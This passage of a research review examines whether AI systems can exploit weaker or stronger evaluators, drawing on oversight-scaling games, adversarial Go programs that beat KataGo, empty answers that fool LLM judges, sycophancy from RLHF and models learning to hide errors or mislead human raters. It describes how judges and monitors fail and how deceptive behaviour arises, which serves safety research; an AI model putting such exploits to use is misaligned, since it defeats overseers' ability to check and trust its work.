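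The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Wargames, if the system's line is nearly flat, making the system stronger hardly changes its odds against a given evaluator. The 9.4% must then come mostly from how much the game favours escape over the weaker monitors, not from the size of the gap.

The fourteen models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest observed gap was 274 points, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest systems won no more than about half their games against the weakest evaluators. The estimate that oversight would succeed only 10% of the time at a gap of 400 points depends on the lines staying straight beyond the data.

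### Limits of Arena ratings and older models

An Arena rating is a proxy for general ability, since it measures how often people prefer a model's answers. People may vote for friendly or well-formatted answers that are no more accurate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a measure of capability from benchmark scores. This measure has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but only 0.70 with Arena's ranking across 69 models. The two comparisons cover different models, and a narrower range of ability among the 69 could explain some of the difference.

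Noise in the measurement of general ability flattens a fitted line. If half the variation in Arena ratings had nothing to do with general ability, each slope would be about half its true size. General ability may therefore matter more than it appears to in the games. But noise can't easily explain why one side's line rises while the other's stays flat in the same game, because essentially the same models, with the same ratings, played both sides.

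The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. Engels and colleagues prompted them to deceive rather than training them to do it. A flat line for these models might reflect how little practice they had at deceiving. Much stronger models, or models that have learned from repeated attempts against a particular evaluator, could have a steeper line.

### Adding a local edge to the model

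The model of Engels and colleagues has a separate line for each role in each game, so it can describe a game that favours evaluators, but not an AI system that is unusually good at one game. Two systems with the same general rating must have the same chance of fooling a given evaluator in any one game. In practice the ratings don't fall exactly on the lines, but the model treats the differences as error, including any that come from a system's unusual skill at one game.

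We can add the missing term. Suppose the system and the evaluator have general ratings g_S and g_E and the same slope, α, and neither role has a built-in advantage. Let δ be the system's offset, which is the number of rating points by which it leads the evaluator in this domain beyond what their general ratings predict. The system's total lead in the domain is then

D = α(g_S − g_E) + δ,

and the evaluator's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). The numbers below are illustrative and use a slope of 0.5.

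| System's general lead | Offset in the system's favour | System's lead in the domain | Evaluator wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +200 | 0 | +100 | 36% |
| +200 | +300 | +400 | 9% |
| +200 | −300 | −200 | 76% |
| −200 | 0 | −100 | 64% |
| −200 | +300 | +200 | 24% |
| −600 | +300 | 0 | 50% |

If a system is 200 points ahead overall, the evaluator has a 36% chance of winning, and an offset of 300 points in the system's favour cuts that to 9%. With the same offset, a system that is 200 points behind overall still wins 76% of the time. A general lead doesn't guarantee success either, since an evaluator that trails by 200 points overall but has a 300-point offset in its own favour also wins 76% of the time.

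The slope α determines how much general ability it takes to make up for an advantage in one domain. A system with a domain offset of δ is even with its evaluator when its general deficit equals δ/α. An offset of 300 therefore makes up for a deficit of 600 points of general rating if the slope is 0.5, and 300 points if the slope is 1. If the slope is zero, only the offset matters. The lower the slope in a domain, the less protection an evaluator gets from being more capable overall.

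An offset of 300 is probably large for two general-purpose AI models. The Arena ratings of the fourteen models have a standard deviation of about 81 points, which corresponds to about 40 points within a game if the slope is 0.5. If ratings in a domain correlate with general ratings at 0.7, the offsets must also have a standard deviation of about 40 points, and two models' offsets then typically differ by a little under 60 points. A difference of 60 makes up for a general deficit of 120 points. Among such models, an advantage in one domain would therefore decide the outcome mostly when the two have similar general ability.

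A person who evaluates work outside their own field could easily face an offset of more than 300 points. An offset of 300 multiplies the system's odds by 5.6. Doctorate holders' scores on GPQA Diamond drop from 81% in their own fields to 22% outside them, a fifteenfold fall in the odds of a correct answer. This comparison suggests that 300 points is not an extreme assumption for human specialists, although answering a question isn't the same as judging someone else's answer.

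### Later studies of ability and judging accuracy

Later research gives better evidence on how judging accuracy depends on the abilities of both the system and its evaluator, though most of it concerns honest mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fifteen models each solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged the solutions of all fifteen without seeing the correct answers.

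Judges caught mistakes less often when the solver was more capable. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a strong model's, a difference of about 400 Elo points. The comparison covers problems on which every model made at least one mistake, so the gap isn't simply due to the strong model failing only on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones build a consistent solution on top of an early mistake.

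A judge can miss a larger share of a stronger solver's errors and still approve fewer wrong answers in total, because the stronger solver makes fewer errors. If a weak model is wrong half the time and a judge misses 32% of its errors, the judge wrongly approves 16% of its answers. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge misses 83% of its errors, the judge wrongly approves about 8%. But a strong model with a reason to submit wrong work might be wrong more often.

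A judge's ability to solve problems in a domain usually predicted how well it judged solutions there. The correlation was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, however, better solvers judged only slightly better. As solving ability rose, judging accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy in the other two domains didn't improve at all. Replacing a small judge with GPT-4o also made little difference when the solutions came from strong models.

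The correlation of 0.9 can't show that ability in the domain matters and general ability doesn't, because AI models that are good in one domain tend to be good in others. Suppose judging depends only on ability in the domain, with a correlation of 0.9, and that ability in the domain correlates with general ability at 0.9. General ability will then correlate with judging at 0.81 even though it contributes nothing of its own. The rising lines of Engels and colleagues have the same problem, because we would expect to see them whether success depended on general ability or domain ability.

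To separate the two, we need cases where they differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to providing them. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and a weaker one judged it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and told the judge whether it agreed with the answer. In the other condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The last column gives the gain in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

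| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model's lead at solving the problems (points) | Judge's gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 |

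The top two pairings have almost the same gap in solving ability, but the critic helped the judge in only one of them. (With a simpler prompt, that gain was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.) The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it didn't help, it was no better than the judge at this, although the stronger model was clearly better at solving the problems. So a gap in solving ability can be misleading even within the right domain, because it doesn't measure the ability to check answers.

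The unsuccessful judges also worked through problems themselves less often. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in 16–31% and otherwise mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that they can't fully separate this checking ability from broader capability because the three successful pairings were also the most capable. But their result is hard to explain with a single general rating, and developers could measure this checking ability before they rely on a critic.

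*AudioProcessBench* (2026) also shows that doing a task and judging work on it are partly separate abilities. It tests models on answering questions about audio recordings and on finding errors in reasoning about them. Models that were better at one were generally better at the other, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering and much weaker at finding errors, and two of Google's small Gemma models were competitive at finding errors despite being weaker at answering.

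Judges also differ in how well their skill carries over from one domain to another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 fairly small models as judges of answers in mathematics and other subjects. The gap between a judge's accuracy in mathematics and its accuracy elsewhere was less than 10 points in some model families and nearly 40 in others. If the other subjects were simply harder to judge, we would expect a similar drop in every family, but weaker judges may lose more on harder tasks, so general ability could still explain part of the variation. A developer who tested one of these judges only on mathematics could badly overestimate its accuracy in other subjects. Size was less informative, as a judge with 4 billion parameters came within 2 points of the best one with 14 billion.

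General strength may be a good enough guide when a developer is choosing a judge from among leading models and nobody is trying to fool it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used some of the strongest models from one half-year as judges to estimate the capability of models released in the next. Replacing the chosen judge with another of the top three changed the squared error of the estimates by a median of 0.30. Switching between comparing answers in pairs and scoring them one at a time made a larger median difference, 0.78. But the candidate judges were all near the top of the general ranking, and an estimate that combines many judgements can be accurate even if the judge regularly misses one kind of error, which is all a system needs to exploit it.

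Recent judges miss some kinds of error far more than others. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for evidence and write reports. Several leading models were fairly good at noticing badly structured uses of software tools but much worse at noticing claims that the evidence didn't support. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, was only 54.5% accurate on tool use and 47.5% accurate on the finished reports. Its advantage may come from its training for programming and tool use, although the paper says this needs a controlled test.

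Adding an offset for each domain would still not be enough, because success can depend on which two models are paired. When a model checks its own work, the gap in ability is zero in every domain. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that such checks bring little benefit, because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. It also found that stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. An Elo rating assigns each player one strength against all opponents, so it can't represent this pattern. For the same reason, it can't represent superhuman Go programs losing to much weaker players who know a particular weakness.

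## Can a system that is weaker overall beat a stronger one?

The board game Go is a good test of whether an AI system must be stronger overall to exploit its evaluator, because overall strength is easy to measure and the best programs are far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

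Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that plays like a beginner but wins over 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How a beginner-level program beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It also searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than the best humans with about 128 or more visits per move.

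The adversary started as a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network loses every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions of KataGo, moved on to the latest version, and then gradually let that version search more.

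A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it was trained on. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that those rules count stones that any human player would treat as already lost, and that KataGo had won by a realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and they trained a new adversary.

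The new adversary wins by actually capturing stones. It gives up a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. A person who had played for a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

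| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, even a billion visits did not produce the right move.

The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points and again by 65.5. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. An old program called GnuGo ranks several grades higher on the same server, and Wang and colleagues rate a program of roughly top-professional strength about 2,100 Elo points above GnuGo. KataGo at 4,096 visits is stronger still. Elo estimates across such a large gap are rough, but they imply that the adversary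 should win fewer than one game in 100,000. The offset from the previous section would have to exceed 2,600 points to produce a 97% win rate.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against one of the top programs on the server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, a different superhuman program, in 6 of 9 games at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on, but its win rates of 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo, are still remarkable for a beginner.

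### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a shortcut for counting the empty points around a group. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he says he is over 70% confident in this general explanation and estimates that such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, leaving little pressure to learn a better method. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem, he adds that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. They also come in an enormous number of variants, depending on the size of the ring, what is inside it and how many empty points each group has left, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo gets wrong.

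KataGo has other weak spots besides rings. Lan and colleagues added two pointless stones to positions from games that another strong program had played against itself. In 58% of the games, they found a place for the stones that made KataGo, at 50 visits, choose a losing move. Amateur players who checked a sample agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of cases. Wang and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, because an attacker who can put stones on the board for both sides has easier ways to win. The attack still shows that KataGo makes elementary mistakes in positions only slightly different from ones it handles well.

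An evaluator can become easier to exploit as it improves. Partway through training, the adversary was winning consistently against the latest KataGo playing without search, but its win rate against a much earlier version was falling. Wang and colleagues looked at the games and found that the early version made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save its stones. It didn't seem to understand the trap any better than the latest version did.

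### Attempts to build a robust Go program

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included a small share of games that start from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

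During this period, Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, called the newest network "probably still quite exploitable" by anyone who set the trap far enough in advance. According to another post in the thread, a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, had reported succeeding with the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Each defence stopped or weakened the attacks it was designed for, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

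They first attacked KataGo's own retrained networks. A new adversary, trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from capturing in return. This attack, which doesn't use a ring, weakens when KataGo searches more, but ring attacks still worked. A ring-based adversary won 65% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the same project. After Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, another ring-based adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

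Next, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never seen the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% at 512 visits. It won almost no games at 4,096 visits, so the arms race gave partial protection.

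The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have caused its trouble with rings that span much of the board. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program from a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings.

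A mixed design looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two kinds of network layer and reduced the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games that the original adversary had already played. Tseng and colleagues had already found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an opponent who can look for a new one.

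KataGo itself switched to transformer networks in August 2026. In its announcements, the project describes them as stronger and more efficient but doesn't mention rings. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, greater strength alone is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

### Strength that runs in circles

A single rating for each player implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Most games combine both patterns. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), both by David Balduzzi and colleagues, show how to separate a game's results into a transitive part, which ranks players in one order, and a cyclic part, which works like rock-paper-scissors.

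Let p(A, B) be A's wins minus A's losses in 100 games against B. A's overall strength, r(A), is the average of p(A, B) over every player B in the group, including A itself, with p(A, A) = 0. The transitive part of p(A, B) is r(A) − r(B), and the cyclic part is the remainder. The table uses invented results for a strong program, an amateur and an adversary.

| Pairing | Wins minus losses | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
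|---|---|---|---|
| Program against amateur | +90 | +20 | +70 |
| Amateur against adversary | +90 | +20 | +70 |
| Program against adversary | −30 | +40 | −70 |

The program's overall strength is 20, the amateur's is 0 and the adversary's is −20. On strength alone, the program should finish 40 games ahead of the adversary, but it finishes 30 games behind because the cyclic part is larger than the difference in strength. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strengths would be zero and only the cyclic part would remain.

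Overall strength also depends on who is in the group. If we add two more copies of the adversary, the program's average falls to 0 and the amateur's rises to 36, even though nobody's play has changed. Similarly, the size of a general gap depends on how the domains are weighted. KataGo's rating games use a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of them are versions of KataGo.

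The distinction also helps explain how self-play could leave a player with such a large weakness. In a purely transitive game, a player that learns to beat its current self gets better against everyone, but in a partly cyclic game, it can keep beating its latest version without ever meeting the strategy that would defeat it.

Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter less as players improve. They pictured a game as a spinning top, with height for overall strength and width for the amount of cyclic structure at that height. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many styles with different weaknesses. It narrows towards perfect play because a perfect player has no weaknesses for a special strategy to exploit.

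If the spinning top model applied to evaluators, a sufficiently capable one would be safe from weaker systems. Wang and colleagues dispute this implication because KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. The conflict is sharper in the model's formal version, which sorts players into layers so that everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the adversarial program, and that program beats KataGo, so all three must be in the same layer. That layer must also include any professional who loses to KataGo and beats the novice, so it stretches from beginners to superhuman programs.

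The claim about perfect play can still be true. KataGo is very strong compared with people, but nobody knows how far it is from perfect play. An evaluator of scientific papers or computer code is probably much further from perfection, and there is no equivalent of the optimal strategy to compare it with. An evaluator's lead over the systems it judges therefore doesn't show that it has reached the narrow part of the spinning top.

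### Empty answers that impress automated judges

Automated judges of text have approved answers with no content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question without reading it. They wrote the reply so that a judge would mistake it for part of its own instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the null model's adjusted win rate was 86.5%, higher than any real model's at the time.

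A null model has no abilities of its own, like the program that fooled essay-grading software with gibberish. But very capable researchers designed its reply and improved it with an automated search, so the result doesn't show that an incapable system could have found that reply by itself.

Later work found that an exploit can require much less design. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues gave language-model judges a question, the correct answer and a response that consisted of only a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing that a solution would follow. Judges, including some based on leading models of the time, often marked these responses as correct. The researchers noticed this when a model they were training against such a judge stopped solving problems and began to produce only the opening phrases. They then trained a judge on examples of empty responses,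 and it rejected nearly all of the ones they tested. As with KataGo's retraining, this is good evidence that the new judge resists the known attack, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a different one.

### Customers who cannot judge the work

People can also exploit customers who are at least as capable as they are overall. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge what they needed even after buying it. Repairs and medical treatment are often credence goods, and the seller both diagnoses the problem and profits from fixing it. A dentist can sell an engineer an unnecessary filling without being cleverer than the engineer, and the engineer could likewise sell the dentist unnecessary structural repairs.

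In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and more than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. In some visits the patient signalled that he had informed himself about his teeth beforehand, but this did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations. A little knowledge may not make an evaluator, here the patient, harder to exploit, or the dentists may have doubted that he had any.

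The type of fraud can depend on what the customer doesn't know. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues took taxi rides in Athens while posing as different kinds of passenger. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were more likely to inflate the bill for those who seemed not to know the local fares. A driver might know more than a foreign visitor only about one city's streets and fares, but that was enough to cheat the visitor.

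Most of the dentists did not recommend unnecessary treatment, though all of them knew more about teeth than the patient did. Some were presumably honest, and others may have feared for their reputation or had no free appointments. Dentists with short waiting times recommended unnecessary treatment more often. An advantage in one domain makes exploitation possible, but whether someone uses it that way depends on their goals and incentives.

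### From Go to evaluation

A system can exploit a target without being more capable overall, at least when it has enough access to that target. The part of KataGo that fails against rings is itself an evaluator. This network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and it gives a losing position a 99% chance. The adversary plays terribly on average across Go positions, but it can choose which positions come up. Similarly, an evaluator's average accuracy offers little protection if the system can steer its work towards the cases the evaluator gets wrong.

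KataGo and the adversary can only play Go, so "overall" here means across Go positions, not across subjects like chemistry and law. The examples of dentists and taxi drivers come closer to a comparison across subjects, although nobody measured the general ability of the dentists, the drivers or their customers.

The adversary also had unusually good access to KataGo. It could not see the network's weights, but it could query the network on any position without limit, and KataGo never changed in response. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A model trained against a fixed AI judge also gets repeated attempts, though usually without direct access to the judge's predictions. A panel of people who change their methods would be a harder target. However, Pelrine needed only the records of the adversary's games, so extensive access may be necessary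 to discover a weakness but not to use it afterwards.

Go also has a definite winner. KataGo's misjudgement becomes clear when it loses its stones, and its developers can add the position to its training. An evaluator that approves a flawed proof may never find out, so the same weakness could last much longer. However, an evaluator can refuse to approve work it doesn't understand, while KataGo has to keep playing however strange the game becomes. A beginner's opening followed by a huge ring would have given most human players a reason to stop and look again.

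## How does a system come to exploit a weakness in its evaluator?

The adversarial Go program found its trap for KataGo because training reinforced whatever won, whereas Kellin Pelrine learned the trap from the program's games and set it on purpose. An AI system can come to exploit its evaluator in either way, but the two ways require different abilities. In the first case, the system only has to stumble on something that wins approval often enough for training to reinforce it, and it doesn't have to understand its evaluator. To exploit an evaluator on purpose, a system has to recognize that someone is judging its work, predict what they will miss, and act on the prediction.

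### Training as the search

Developers train most language models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely if it was rewarded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers, usually through a reward model that predicts those judgements. A wrong answer that looks right therefore gets the same reward as a correct one.

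Suppose a model gives some right answers, some wrong answers that look convincing, and some that are obviously wrong. The evaluator approves 90% of the right answers, 90% of the convincing wrong ones, and 10% of the obviously wrong ones. After each round, training adjusts the model so that each kind's share of its answers matches that kind's share of the approvals.

| | Right | Convincing but wrong | Obviously wrong | Approved |
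|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, at the start | 1% | 5% | 94% | 15% |
| Hard task, after three rounds | 16% | 82% | 2% | 88% |
| Easier task, at the start | 20% | 5% | 75% | 30% |
| Easier task, after three rounds | 80% | 20% | 0% | 90% |

The evaluator has the same weakness on both tasks. On the easier task, the model ends up right 80% of the time, because right answers were four times as common as convincing wrong ones when training began. On the hard task, convincing wrong answers were five times as common as right ones, so training mostly produces convincing wrong answers. In this example, a more capable system would exploit its evaluator less, because it could earn approval with right answers.

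*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a common exploit of this kind, in which a model agrees with a false belief that the user has hinted at. The paper represents the strength of training by a number N, and a larger N means a stronger preference for the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose that 5% of a model's candidate answers flatter the user and that the reward model always scores those highest. Picking the best of 16 candidates then gives a flattering answer 56% of the time, and picking the best of 64 gives one 96% of the time, even though the model is no better at flattery.

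### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when the evaluator can't see everything the system does. In the paper's model, each sequence of events has a true value to the evaluator, G. The evaluator sees only a trace of the events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequences might have produced it. The apparent value, G_obs, is the average of G over those sequences, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. With enough feedback, training selects the behaviour with the highest average *apparent* value.

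The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- Deceptive inflation: the system's behaviour has a higher apparent value, and the evaluator overestimates it more on average.
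- Overjustification: the system's behaviour has a lower true value, and the evaluator underestimates it less on average. The system has paid a real cost to make a good impression, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

The paper's central theorem covers cases where events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour isn't among those that look best, then training must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

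For any behaviour, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation (E⁺) minus the average underestimation (E⁻). The behaviour that training selects looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected behaviour. It must therefore have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the best behaviour. If overestimation is higher, the behaviour counts as deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If underestimation is lower, it counts as overjustification, since it is also worse.

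Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. It can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try CUDA with a command that hides error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts a further r points. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

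The table applies their formulas with r set to 5. In the first situation, CUDA has a 50% chance of working and the evaluator's suspicion is 20%. In the second, the chance is 20% and the suspicion is 60%.

| Behaviour | First situation: true value | First situation: apparent value | Second situation: true value | Second situation: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
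| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 1 | 5 | −5 | −1.8 |

In the first situation, the assistant should try CUDA and log any errors, but it learns in training to hide them because doing so has the highest apparent value. The evaluator overestimates the value of doing so by 4 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation.

In the second situation, the evaluator is suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant. The assistant ought to stop after installing the drivers, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But the evaluator now suspects that a log mentioning only the drivers is hiding an error. The assistant therefore learns in training to attempt the CUDA installation anyway, because the error message proves that it hid nothing, and this is called overjustification. Making an evaluator more suspicious can thus replace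 hidden errors with overjustification.

The theorem does not require the system to be more intelligent than the evaluator. The assistant chooses between a few commands, and the evaluator may be an excellent reasoner. The assistant's only advantage is access, because it acts on the full state of the computer while the evaluator has only a log. In the theory, the problem disappears if the evaluator both reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

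They also trained simple simulated agents on the CUDA example, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted. A modified training method, which accounted for the evaluator's limited view, found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the hiding command, so the feedback couldn't fully reveal which of the two the evaluator preferred.

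The theorem describes the end point of ideal training with unlimited feedback. It doesn't establish how often real systems reach that point or whether they would fool people.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. A version of Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark.

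For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the researchers first watched people check code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

Paid evaluators then judged 250 questions or problems per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

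| Task | Source of the reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

These results are increases of 24 and 18 percentage points, or 59% and 62% in relative terms, though people often cite them as increases of 24% and 18%. The models' accuracy barely changed.

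After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented quotations and statistics that readers found more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazy.

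Llama 2's accuracy was close to chance, so it was not a better reader than the people it misled. The benchmark's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could judge these questions. The evaluators had the skill and, in principle, the information, but three minutes was not enough to check an argument against a long passage.

### What went wrong with the experiment

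The study's main claim was that standard training produces this behaviour without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. The training cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. On the programming task, the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

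Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes on a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they put the shortened passages back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the model was no longer exploiting the reward. That definition is strict, because a model that earns more approval without becoming more accurate is also a concern.

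In an earlier version of the critique, the original researchers replied that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. One reader objected that the published paper had presented its setup as natural and hadn't mentioned these choices.

The criticism weakens the study as evidence about how developers train models, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a system can exploit people who are more capable than it is. The faulty setup resembles the hard task in the invented example, since the model could rarely find the right answer but could always produce a persuasive argument. Those arguments persuaded people who did have the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, though, so nobody knows whether false approvals would rise after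 proper training. They also looked less closely at the programming task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there.

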